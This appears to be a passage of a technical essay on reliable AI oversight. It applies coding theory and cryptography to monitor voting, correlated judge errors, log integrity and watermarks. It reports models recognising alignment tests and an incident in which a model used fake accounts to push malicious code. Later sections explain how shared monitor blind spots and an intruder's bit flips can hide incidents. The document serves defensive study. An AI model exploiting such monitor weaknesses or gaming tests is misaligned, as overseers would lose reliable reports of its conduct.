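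More realistic tests help somewhat. UK AISI rebuilt its test environment until models could no longer reliably distinguish ordinary tasks run inside it from real use. But when asked, the models could still tell alignment tests from harmless real work because of the tasks themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in replays of the July incident, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognizing the test.

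An operator can avoid part of the problem by planting some cases further along the path. If the auditor inserts a finished record of an incident directly into the log, the reporter never sees it and so cannot recognise it as planted. Tracking that record shows whether information is lost in storage, in summaries, at the monitor or with the human reviewer, although a monitor that is itself a language model might also notice something artificial. This method cannot test the link from conduct to record, so the operator needs evidence for that link that does not come from the reporter.

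## Correcting random errors with repeated reports

Coding theory was developed to handle random errors, such as when a record shows an incident but the monitor misreads it by chance. The simplest remedy is the *repetition code*, in which the sender transmits each bit several times and the receiver takes the majority value. With three copies, the only codewords are 000 and 111. They differ in three positions, so the receiver can correct any single error. The code's rate is 1/3, meaning that one bit of information takes three transmitted bits. An operator can get the same protection without changing the reporter by giving every report to three monitors and acting on the majority verdict.

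### The error of a majority

Let n be an odd number of monitors, each of which errs with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that a particular group of k monitors errs while the rest are right is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and there are C(n,k) ways to choose the group. The majority errs when k is more than half of n, so its error is

Pₙ(p) = Σ C(n,k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

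For three monitors this is 3p² − 2p³. In the running example p is 1%, so the majority is wrong on 0.03% of reports. False alarms fall from about 100 a day to about 3, and missed incidents fall from one every ten days to about one a year. A majority vote of five monitors would raise one false alarm every ten days.

Majority voting reduces errors only while p is below one half. If each of three monitors misreads 60% of some unusual kind of incident, the majority misreads 65% of them. This can happen even when each monitor's average error rate across all incidents is 1%.

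### When the monitors share the mistake

Now suppose that all three monitors misread the same 100 clean reports each day, perhaps because each mistakes a routine clean-up command for a destructive one. Their verdicts are always identical, so the majority vote makes the same errors as any one of them. The operator runs three monitors and still gets 100 false alarms, all of them unanimous.

Most real cases lie somewhere between these extremes. A simple model splits the error into a shared part and a private part. With probability s, something about the report makes every monitor wrong. Otherwise each monitor errs independently with probability r. Then

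- one monitor errs with probability p = s + (1 − s)r
- the majority errs with probability s + (1 − s)Pₙ(r), which is never less than s.

Adding monitors reduces the private part of the error rate but not the shared part, s. If 0.2 percentage points of the 1% error rate are shared, three monitors raise about 22 false alarms a day, and a thousand would still raise 20. The monitors would also still miss about 7 incidents a year, however many the operator added.

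In this model, the correlation between two monitors' errors is ρ = s(1 − p)/((1 − s)p). When errors are rare, this is close to s/p, the share of each monitor's errors that all the other monitors also make. With a correlation of 0.39, which one of the studies below measured, the floor would be about 39 false alarms a day.

In more complex models, correlations between pairs of monitors do not determine the floor. Suppose three monitors each misread 100 of 10,000 clean reports, and every pair shares 10 mistakes. If all three monitors share the same 10 mistakes, the majority is wrong 10 times. If each pair shares a different 10, the majority is wrong 30 times, even though the pairwise correlations are the same and all three monitors never misread the same report.

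Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that if all the models are wrong on a share β of questions, no vote among their answers, and no rule for picking one of them, can be right more often than 1 − β. The paper proposes measuring β directly. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems (5.2%), about two and a half times the share that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. That factor is rough because 17 is a small count. An operator who uses this method will have the same difficulty, because at a shared error rate of 0.2% a thousand graded reports would contain only about two shared mistakes.

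### A million steps without an error

The strongest evidence for voting comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that errs once in a hundred moves would be expected to go wrong long before finishing.

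In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, make one move per call. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. For every move, the system sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other. The system completed the whole solution without a mistake.

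Suppose the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one. The probability that the right answer is the first to lead by k votes is

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If the model errs once in a thousand moves and k is 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves, which gives a 99.9% chance of finishing the puzzle. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long needs little extra voting.

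The result depended on several conditions. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. At each step, the right answer had to be more likely than any single wrong one. The system threw away answers that ran past 750 tokens (word fragments) or broke the required format, because both problems tended to appear when the model's reasoning had gone wrong. When a program repaired badly formatted answers instead, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps.

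Most importantly, the errors were nearly independent. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong in both. At an error rate of one in a thousand, about ten steps would have gone wrong in both runs if the errors had been fully shared. Even so, one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting.

The method failed on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. *LEAD* (2026) reports that more votes did not improve performance because errors cluster on a few hard steps, where the model repeatedly chooses the same wrong move. On those steps, a wrong move is more likely than the right one, which violates the method's main condition.

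A monitor's task may be closer to Checkers Jumping than to Hanoi. In Hanoi, the correct move follows from the position given in the prompt. A monitor judging whether a deletion was authorised may need an email that is not in the log, in which case every copy of the monitor lacks the same fact.

### How often different models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using existing results from two public leaderboards with 349 and 71 models. On the smaller one, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models that shared a developer or architecture agreed more often in their errors, so using models from different companies should make errors more independent. However, more accurate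 models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

That statistic does not transfer directly to one-bit reports, because two monitors that both misread a yes-or-no report always agree. The relevant measure is how often they misread the same report. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared errors among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

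Kohli converts the correlation into a number of *effective votes*. The average of k equally correlated errors varies (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k times as much as a single one, whereas the average of m independent errors varies 1/m times as much. Setting the two equal gives

m = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more such judges can never raise that figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, while unanimous verdicts from nine independent judges of the same quality would almost always have been right. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, later used 32 judges on tasks from the same collection and still got the equivalent of only about two independent votes.

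These figures probably overstate the problem for clear-cut incidents. The studies deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and each counted a judge as wrong whenever it disagreed with the human majority, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

Most of this objection does not apply to questions with a documented right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models answered a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

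| Task | Panel | Majority vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference, MNLI (Kohli) | 9 models | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence inference, SNLI (Kohli) | 9 models | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation, AlphaNLI (Kohli) | 9 models | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law (Manrique and colleagues) | 15 models | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Shared mistakes, more than weak members, explain most of the Colombian panel's shortfall. The worst member scored only 0.577, but the average was 0.75, and 15 independent voters with that accuracy would reach about 98% by majority. Some of the shared mistakes arose because a few of the hardest questions depended on a document that the prompt left out, or on a court ruling too recent for the models' training data. The equivalent in a reporting path would be an uninformative record, which adding more readers would not fix. The vote still beat 11 of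 the 15 models, so it would help an operator who couldn't tell which model was best.

Even a different type of monitor may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with Jev, a "decision model" that returns only probabilities over permitted answers. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors on graded criteria, three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts, against about 50% if the errors had been independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5%, against an expected 48%. Human raters had disagreed on most of Jev's cases, so doubtful labels explain part of this overlap, but the language models also repeated Jev's errors where the raters were unanimous. No jury drawn from the judges was significantly more accurate than its best member.

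Some results favour panels. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, estimated that its 21 judge configurations were worth 2.6 votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Such gains seem uncommon. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found that a vote of three models beat its best member in 10% of possible trios on one benchmark, 5% on another and 0.6% on a third.

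### More copies or more different monitors

Repeated readings by one model remove the randomness in how it samples its answers but not its systematic errors. An operator should therefore first run the same monitor twice on cases whose correct answers are known. If most mistakes disappear on the second run, repeated runs are a cheap remedy, but if the same reports are wrong both times, the money is better spent on a different monitor.

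In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By the formula above, three judges from three families are worth 1.8 independent votes, and an unlimited number from one family are worth only 1.9.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, are more sceptical about mixing families. They start from an exact formula for the probability that two monitors with error rates p₁ and p₂ both accept a false claim:

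p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Across 15 open models, pairing monitors from different model families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 for one kind of simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations. The rate at which both monitors accepted a false claim fell only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly for a second kind of classifier. They conclude that the monitors' accuracy matters more than their family.

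This conclusion depends on error rates of around 20%, at which coincidence accounts for much of the overlap. When monitors err less often, coincidence accounts for less of it, so reducing the correlation removes a larger share of the joint misses. In the running example, each monitor misses 1% of incidents, and coincidence accounts for only 0.01 percentage points of the joint miss rate. Both monitors miss the same 0.37% of incidents when ρ is 0.36, and 0.27% when ρ is 0.26. If the correlations carry over to monitors this accurate, changing family would remove about a quarter of the joint misses.

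Individual accuracy alone is also a poor guide to choosing a panel. Li and colleagues started from panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. The panels became 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, even though the replacements ranked 15th or lower in individual accuracy and the judges they replaced ranked in the top six. The replaced judges had largely duplicated the others. An added monitor helps most when it provides information the others don't, and a later section gives an exact rule for this.

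Operators rarely know the true answers on live traffic, but they can detect some shared errors without them. Gorbett and colleagues give each monitor a claim and its opposite in separate questions, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two monitors each accept both claims, they must have made the same error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. For a reporting path, the pair could be "this job deleted a backup" and "this job deleted no backup". The check cannot expose monitors that accept the false claim and reject the true one. If a pair is badly worded and both claims could be true, accepting both does not prove an error.

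### How many flags should raise an alarm

A majority is the right threshold only if it suits the costs. For three independent monitors with 1% error, the operator can choose between:

| Flags needed | False alarms a day | Missed incidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 297 | 0.004 |
| 2 of 3 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01 | 108 |

Moving from three flags to two adds about 3 false alarms a day and prevents 0.29 missed incidents a day. This is worth doing if a miss is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm, which it usually is. Moving from two flags to one adds another 294 false alarms a day and prevents about one miss a year, so it is worth doing only if a miss is at least about 99,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

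Shared errors change this calculation. If all the monitors miss the same 0.2% of incidents, about 7 misses a year remain even when a single flag raises the alarm. The operator would get 297 false alarms a day and almost none of the protection shown in the first row.

All of these thresholds assume monitors that err by accident; deliberately false monitors call for different ones.

### Asking again when monitors disagree

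The third reading of a report is usually unnecessary, because the first two nearly always agree. If the third monitor reads only the reports on which the first two disagree, the final verdicts stay the same and the average falls from 3 readings per report to 2.02. Under the million-step rule, monitors read each report until one verdict leads by two. This takes 2.04 readings on average and produces one false alarm a day, compared with three for the majority of three. There are fewer false alarms because a tie must be followed by two matching verdicts instead of one.

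*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system of this kind, which adds agents when a vote is contested, up to 13. The paper reports 3.4 errors per million actions, the manufacturing standard its title refers to. Its basic error formula assumes independent errors, but the studies above give little reason to expect independence from a mixture of well-known models.

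Disagreement between classifiers triggers another reading, but they sometimes make the same mistake. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the second classifier disagreed on about 40% of the better one's mistakes, so the other 60% would have passed without another reading. An operator should therefore also send a small random sample of unanimous verdicts for checking, because no other part of the scheme can reveal shared mistakes that produce no contradictions.

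### Numbered reports and "all well" messages

Voting cannot recover a report that never arrives. If the reporter writes only when something has happened and 1% of messages are lost at random, the monitor misses about 37 incident reports a year in the running example, and each time it assumes that nothing happened.

The operator makes these losses visible by requiring one numbered report per job, including uneventful jobs. When 4,011 is followed by 4,013, the monitor can tell that 4,012 is missing and ask for it again. Of 10,000 daily reports, about 100 go missing at first, one is still missing after a repeat request, and a second request reduces this to one every hundred days. Numbering turns errors into erasures, which reduce a channel's capacity less. A channel that flips 1% of its bits carries at most 0.919 bits per use, while one that erases 1% carries up to 0.99.

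The software that starts the jobs should assign the numbers, because a reporter that numbers its own reports can omit a job without leaving a gap in the numbering.

If reports stop altogether after 4,013, the monitor can't tell from the numbers, because no later number arrives to reveal a gap. A regular "all well" message, which engineers call a heartbeat, covers this case. Suppose the reporter sends one every minute with the number of its latest report, and the monitor raises an alarm after three in a row fail to arrive. If 1% of messages are lost at random, the chance of losing three in a row is one in a million, so a false alarm occurs about once in two years, and the monitor notices a real stoppage after about three minutes. The heartbeat has to come from the process that writes the reports, because a separate timer would keep sending "all well" after that process had crashed.

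### Where to spend costly checks

Some checks, such as an hour of review by an engineer, are much more accurate than a second model but also much more expensive. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, models oversight with such checks as a channel whose error rate depends on which tasks the operator reviews. A task passes through the channel with error probability ε₀ if it is not reviewed and a lower probability ε₁ if it is. Each review uses one unit of the budget, which covers a share B of tasks.

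Azevedo proves a capacity theorem for the case in which the operator picks tasks for review at random, without regard to their content, and logs which ones it reviewed. The capacity is then

C(B) = (1 − B)(1 − H(ε₀)) + B(1 − H(ε₁)).

The proof treats the log as part of the channel's output. Reviews are independent of the message, so the information that gets through is the average over reviewed and unreviewed tasks, weighted by how often each occurs. Shannon's random coding argument then shows that reliable codes exist at any rate below C(B), and Fano's inequality rules them out above it. The capacity of several such channels in series cannot exceed that of the weakest.

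Suppose unreviewed verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, reviewed ones are wrong 2% of the time, and there is budget to review a fifth of the tasks. The capacity is then 0.597 bits per use, up from 0.531 with no reviews. If nobody records which verdicts were reviewed, it drops to 0.584, because the receiver can no longer give those verdicts more weight. Keeping that record takes almost no effort and preserves about a fifth of the gain.

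The theorem does not specify which reports an operator should check. Most operators would review the suspicious ones, but the theorem assumes that the choice does not depend on content. Azevedo leaves open the case of policies that adapt to what they have observed. That case matters a great deal in the running example, where two independent monitors disagree on about 200 reports a day. If an engineer who is always right reads those 200, about one false alarm a day remains. If the engineer reads 200 reports at random and a single monitor handles the rest, 98 remain. If the two monitors had a shared error of 0.2%, reviewing their disagreements would still leave about 21.

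The theorem also relies on Shannon's assumption that the sender encodes long blocks of messages, which agents writing ordinary logs do not do. Azevedo's evidence consists of simulations and one partly reconstructed workflow, so nobody has yet shown how well the formula's predictions hold in a working review system.

One of Azevedo's warnings applies even without error-correcting codes. If reviewers correct 70% of the errors of a system that is right two thirds of the time, the corrected output is right 90% of the time. An operator who sees only the corrected output will overestimate the system's accuracy by about a third, and may then cut the reviews that raised it. The log should therefore keep each monitor's first verdict next to the corrected one.

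## Protecting reports from deliberate alteration in transit

In the running example, random noise at a rate of 1% hides about one incident every ten days. Now suppose the reporter is honest, but an intruder on the log server can choose which 1% of the day's 10,000 one-bit reports to flip. That allows 100 flips, and the intruder needs only ten to change every incident report to "nothing to report". Coding theorists call errors chosen by an opponent *adversarial noise*.

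A short code gives little protection against an intruder who chooses which bits to flip. With the five-bit codewords from the first section, the day's reports take 50,000 bits, and the intruder can flip up to 500 of them. Two flips are enough to make a report of a destructive change read as "nothing to report", so 20 flips can hide ten destructive changes. The operator needs one long code for the whole day's reports. Each report then depends on many bits, so the intruder cannot concentrate the flips on the few that matter.

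### How much capacity an opponent can destroy

The damage depends on what the opponent can see. Chen, Jaggi and Langberg (2014), in *A characterization of the capacity of online (causal) binary channels*, compare opponents who may each flip at most a fraction p of the bits. An *oblivious* opponent knows the code but not the codeword, and leaves the capacity at 1 − H(p), the same as random noise. An *omniscient* opponent sees the whole codeword before acting. Nobody knows the exact capacity in that case. A *causal* opponent sees each bit as the sender transmits it and must decide at once whether to flip it. For this opponent, Chen and colleagues proved that the capacity is

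C(p) = min α(1 − H(p̄/α)), where α = 1 − 4(p − p̄) and p̄ ranges from 0 to p,

as long as p is below one quarter. From one quarter upwards it is zero.

The formula comes from the "babble-and-push" attack in *Upper Bounds on the Capacity of Binary Channels with Causal Adversaries* (Dey, Jaggi and colleagues, 2012). In a block of n bits, the opponent first flips p̄n of the opening αn bits, chosen at random. The receiver can learn at most nα(1 − H(p̄/α)) bits of information from this opening part. If the message is longer than that, several codewords still fit what the receiver has seen, and the opponent picks one of them as a decoy. In the rest of the block, wherever the true codeword differs from the decoy, the opponent flips the bit with probability one half. The received word ends up about halfway between the two codewords, so the receiver can't tell which one the sender chose.

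Two codewords typically differ in about half their bits, so pushing the word halfway from one to the other requires flipping about a quarter of the remaining bits. At p = 1/4, the opponent can do this from the first bit, without babbling. No choice of codewords avoids the problem, because the Plotkin bound implies that any set of 2n + 1 words of n bits contains two that differ in fewer than half their positions.

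Dey and colleagues also found the best way to divide the flips. For p above about 0.08, p̄ should be (1 − 4p)/8.44, which gives a capacity of about 0.88(1 − 4p). Below that, the causal opponent reduces the capacity no more than random noise does. The table gives capacities in bits per use. It also includes erasures, for which the causal opponent reduces the capacity from 1 − p to 1 − 2p.

| Fraction p | Random flips | Causal opponent's flips | Random erasures | Causal opponent's erasures |
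|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

For an operator with little to send, the threshold matters more than the rate. The day's 114 bits of incident reports would fit within the capacity of 10,000 channel uses until the opponent could flip 24.7% of the transmitted bits, and at a slightly higher fraction no report could be sent reliably.

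The opponent's advantage depends on seeing the current bit. If the opponent must decide whether to alter each bit using only bits sent at least a fixed fraction of the block earlier, the capacity returns to 1 − H(p). Capacity also depends on symbol size. When each symbol is a large record, the capacity is a fraction 1 − 2p of the total, even against an omniscient opponent, and the threshold rises to one half. Reed–Solomon codes, a standard family, achieve this capacity.

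### Correcting more than a quarter of the bits

When the opponent alters more than one quarter of the transmission, the receiver can still *list-decode*, which means producing a short list of messages that includes the true one. To pick the true message from the list, the receiver needs something the opponent cannot imitate.

A sender and receiver who share a secret can protect a report from deliberate bit flips. Guruswami and Smith (2010), in *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels*, describe how the sender can shuffle the bits into a secret order and flip a secret selection of them. The opponent doesn't know where each bit of the encoded report ends up, so even carefully chosen flips act like random noise, and the capacity is 1 − H(p) when the fraction p of bits the opponent flips is below one half. Lipton showed in 1994 that if the opponent has limited computing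 power, the two sides need to share only a short random seed, because a pseudorandom generator can expand it. But they must use a fresh part of the expanded secret for every message and stay synchronized.

Micali, Peikert and colleagues, in *Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise*, avoid the shared secret by using a digital signature, which only the sender can produce but anyone can check. Their scheme works as follows:

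1. The sender attaches a counter to the message and signs the two together.
2. The sender encodes message, counter and signature as one codeword, then increases the counter.
3. The receiver list-decodes whatever arrives and discards every candidate whose signature is invalid.
4. Of the candidates left, the receiver keeps the one with the highest counter.

The counter stops the opponent from pushing the received word towards an old codeword, whose signature is still valid. To make the receiver accept a wrong message, the opponent would have to forge the sender's signature on something the sender never signed. The scheme is therefore as secure as the signature, and it works for any error rate below one half. Micali and colleagues also prove that the sender's secret key, the counter and the limit on the opponent's computing power are all necessary in their setting. If the sender had no secret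 key, for example, the opponent could run the encoder on other messages and look for a codeword close to the real one.

The tradeoff is a low rate. With the best codes they cite, the rate shrinks as the fourth power of the margin between the error rate and one half, so halving the margin divides the rate by sixteen. Guruswami and Smith constructed better list-decodable codes for opponents whose running time has a known polynomial bound. Combined with signatures, these codes permit unique decoding at rates up to Shannon's limit of 1 − H(p). At 40% errors, the limit is 0.029 bits per use, or 290 bits from the day's 10,000 uses, which is still more than the operator needs.

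Limiting the opponent's computing power is not enough by itself. Guruswami and Smith proved that, without keys or other advance arrangements, no code with a positive rate can guarantee unique decoding when the opponent can alter more than a quarter of the bits, even if it decides what to do with each bit by looking at that bit alone. *Transparent error correcting in a computationally bounded world* (2020) achieves unique decoding with public random values instead of secret keys, but it relies on a cryptographic hash function with strong properties, which the paper proves only for an idealised random function.

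All of these codes assume that the opponent can alter only part of the message. An intruder who can rewrite one log entry can usually rewrite the entire file, and no code can recover a record that someone has replaced completely. So in most software systems, the operator first needs to detect alteration.

### Detecting alteration with a key

A *message authentication code*, or MAC, uses a secret key that the sender and receiver share. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the message, and sends the tag with the message. The receiver recomputes the tag from the message that arrived and rejects the message if the tags differ.

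For example, let the key be two secret numbers, a and b, between 0 and 100, and let the tag for message m be the remainder when am + b is divided by 101. Suppose report 2 means "destructive change", report 0 means "nothing to report", and the key is a = 37 and b = 58. The tag for report 2 is 132 − 101 = 31. An opponent who wants to replace report 2 with report 0 needs the tag for 0, which is b. Seeing report 2 and its tag doesn't help, because for every possible value of b, exactly one value of a gives report 2 the tag 31. The opponent can only guess, with a 1 in 101 chance of being right.

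With a 128-bit tag, the chance would be negligible. But if the sender used the same key for a second report, the opponent could solve two equations for a and b. Practical MACs therefore use a pseudorandom function, so that one key can safely protect many messages.

Anyone who can check a MAC can also create one, so a MAC cannot prove to a third party that the sender rather than the monitor wrote the report. Signatures solve this problem because the sender signs with a private key and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Under the usual security standard, even an opponent who has obtained signatures on messages of their own choice must be unable to sign a new message. If an outside auditor may later have to decide whether the operator or monitor edited the records, the operator should use signatures.

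Neither method prevents an opponent from deleting a report or sending an old one again. Yesterday's "all well" message still has a valid tag today. The report numbers from the previous section solve this, provided the tag covers the number as well as the text and the receiver remembers which numbers have arrived.

Tags also let an error-correcting code handle more altered shares. Suppose the operator uses a Reed–Solomon code to divide each record into ten shares on ten machines, so that any four shares are enough to rebuild it. The code has minimum distance 7, so without tags it can correct up to three altered shares. If every share has its own tag, the receiver knows which shares to discard. Alterations then become erasures, and the receiver can rebuild the record even after losing six shares.

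For stored logs, the operator can link the entries with a *cryptographic hash*, a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same one. Each entry's fingerprint covers its own text and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = hash(hᵢ₋₁, i, entryᵢ).

If someone edits or removes entry 4,012, its fingerprint and every later one change. An auditor who holds the day's last fingerprint can recompute the chain and see that the result no longer matches.

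The chain alone does not stop an intruder who can write to the log, because the intruder can also recompute all the later fingerprints. The operator must therefore regularly send the latest fingerprint to a place the intruder cannot reach. In the running example, the log grows by about 417 entries an hour. If the operator sends out one fingerprint an hour and someone breaks in 40 minutes after the last, the intruder can rewrite only about 280 entries without contradicting a fingerprint already sent. This schedule requires 24 short messages a day. The intruder can still falsify new entries, since the chain protects only what the log already contained.

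Detecting an alteration does not recover the original report. An opponent who alters every message leaves the monitor with 10,000 rejections and no information about the jobs. That is still much better than 10,000 false all-clears, as long as the operator investigates the rejections instead of dismissing them as technical faults.

### Authentication without a key

Some channels let a receiver detect tampering even though the two sides share no key. The receiver must decode correctly when there is no opponent, and must either decode correctly or reject the message when there is one. *Authentication over Arbitrarily Varying Channels with Causal Adversaries* (Bakshi, Dey and colleagues, 2026) studies an opponent who sees everything the receiver has received so far and then chooses how the channel will treat the next symbol. If the sender may make random choices while encoding, the authentication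 capacity is either zero or the full Shannon capacity of the undisturbed channel, so where this protection is possible, it does not lower the maximum rate.

Which of the two applies depends on whether the channel is *overwritable*, roughly meaning that the opponent can make the receiver see exactly what an undisturbed transmission of a different symbol would have produced. Several versions of this condition differ in what the opponent has to know. A channel is *I-overwritable* if the opponent can do this when they know the current symbol. It is *distribution-overwritable* if they can do it knowing only the probabilities with which the sender picks the symbol, whatever those probabilities are. Distribution-overwritable channels have zero capacity even if the sender randomises. If the message fixes every symbol the sender transmits, I-overwritability is enough to make the capacity zero.

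Suppose an opponent can flip any bit on a channel, as often as they like, and the message determines every bit sent. The opponent can watch until they have a good idea of the message, work out the remaining bits, and flip those that differ from the bits of a false message. The receiver then sees a perfect transmission of the false message, so the channel's capacity is zero.

Now let the sender choose some bits at random. If such a bit is 0 with probability r and the opponent leaves it alone with probability q, the receiver sees a 0 with probability

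rq + (1 − r)(1 − q).

For any r strictly between 0 and 1, no choice of q makes this equal 1. When r = 1/2, it equals 1/2 for every q. The opponent can flip the bit but cannot force it to a chosen value, and the authentication capacity rises from zero to 1 bit per use.

The code uses this by assigning a different set of positions to each message. The sender transmits 0 at the positions for the true message and random bits everywhere else. The receiver accepts a message only if its positions all contain zeros. Suppose a false message has 20 positions that the true message does not share. To make the receiver accept it, the opponent would have to turn 20 random bits into zeros without seeing them, which has about a one in a million chance of succeeding.

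This code is slow, so Bakshi and colleagues use it only for a short tag that follows the message. An ordinary code carries the message at close to full capacity, and the tag's length grows only with the logarithm of the message's length. *On Authentication against a Myopic Adversary using Stochastic Codes* (Bakshi and Kosut, 2023) had used the same two-part design against an opponent who sees a noisy version of the entire codeword.

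A channel can have zero capacity even if the opponent's attacks usually fail. In the proof by Bakshi and colleagues, the opponent guesses the true message, picks a false one and overwrites the rest of the transmission. On a binary channel, the proof guarantees that this attack succeeds at least about 0.6% of the time. That guaranteed rate does not fall as the code gets longer, so the sender cannot make errors as rare as desired.

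Few reporting paths in software meet the conditions for the positive result. The sender's randomness helps only if the opponent must act before seeing the current bit. The bit-flip channel has zero authentication capacity against an omniscient opponent, even when the sender randomises. A compromised relay is omniscient because it holds the complete report before passing it on. An operator whose reports travel through servers therefore needs keys. Keyless authentication is better suited to a physical link, such as radio, where an opponent has to interfere with the signal as it passes.

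### Marks that survive editing

A MAC check fails if anyone changes even a comma. This strictness suits logs, but people and programs often crop and reformat reasoning traces before a monitor reads them. A *watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as the output of a particular model, and a good one can survive some editing. Christ and Gunn (2024) built one from a new kind of code in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*.

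A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and separate sampling software then chooses one at random. The watermark replaces the randomness in that choice, so the model doesn't need to cooperate.

For simplicity, suppose each token is a single bit, and the model gives 1 a probability of 0.3. The software reads a seed bit x. If x is 0, it writes 0. If x is 1, it writes 1 with probability 0.6. When x is a fair coin flip, the software writes 1 with probability 0.3, the same probability the model gave it, yet the text matches the seed 80% of the time. In general, if the model gives 1 a probability of p, the match rate is 1/2 + min(p, 1 − p). The text is therefore a noisy copy of the seed, and a detector can treat it as a received word.

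If every response used the same seed, users would notice that some words were unusually common in certain positions. The sampler instead draws a fresh codeword each time from a *pseudorandom code*. Without the key, no efficient program can tell these codewords from random bits. With the key, the detector knows many *parity checks*, which are small sets of positions whose bits add up to an even number in every error-free codeword. In unrelated text, about half the checks hold by chance. If each bit is wrong with probability e, a check on t positions holds with probability

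1/2 + (1 − 2e)ᵗ/2.

With the 20% error rate from the example and three positions per check, each check has a 60.8% chance of holding in marked text. If a detector runs 1,000 checks, about 608 should hold in marked text and about 500 in unmarked text, where chance typically shifts the count by only about 16 either way.

But checks this small are not secret. A codeword of 1,000 bits has about 166 million sets of three positions, few enough for an opponent to try them all. With ten positions per check, the share of checks that hold in marked text falls to 50.3%. The detector would then need about 250,000 checks to see a difference of three standard deviations, and the codeword would have to be longer than 250,000 bits. These figures ignore the extra noise that the encoder adds for secrecy. They illustrate why theorems about "sufficiently long" text do not guarantee that a monitor can verify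 a one-page trace.

The code's secrecy depends on unproved assumptions, chiefly that noisy codewords of a random linear code look random to any efficient program. One variant uses a second, less established assumption. A reviewer pointed out an attack that made this assumption false for the parameters in an earlier version of the paper, so Christ and Gunn changed the parameters to avoid it.

*Watermarking Language Models with Error Correcting Codes* (2024) instead uses an ordinary code. The sampler hashes the preceding text, encodes the result and steers the next bits towards that codeword. The detector recomputes the codeword and counts mismatches. About half the bits mismatch in unmarked text, and fewer do in marked text. Because the codeword depends on the preceding text, an edit there can also make the comparison unreliable for the bits that follow.

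### What the marks cannot yet withstand

Christ and Gunn's watermark can survive random substitutions at any constant rate below one half. It can also survive random deletions if the text has few repeated words. Deliberate insertions and deletions are much harder to handle, because one added word shifts everything after it and the parity checks then apply to the wrong positions.

Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, solved the problem of shifted symbols by making each symbol an index to a position in the codeword, so the detector can still place it. Their scheme can withstand a constant fraction of deliberate edits, but it needs a very large set of symbols and correspondingly unpredictable text. Binary codes that tolerate a constant fraction of edits exist only with a secret encoding key and under a less standard assumption.

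*High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the first binary design in which the encoding key can be public. The design can correct about n¹⁻ᶜ edits in a codeword of n bits, where c is a constant between 0 and 1, so the share of edits it tolerates shrinks as the codeword grows. If c were one half, it could correct roughly 100 edits in 10,000 bits and 1,000 in a million.

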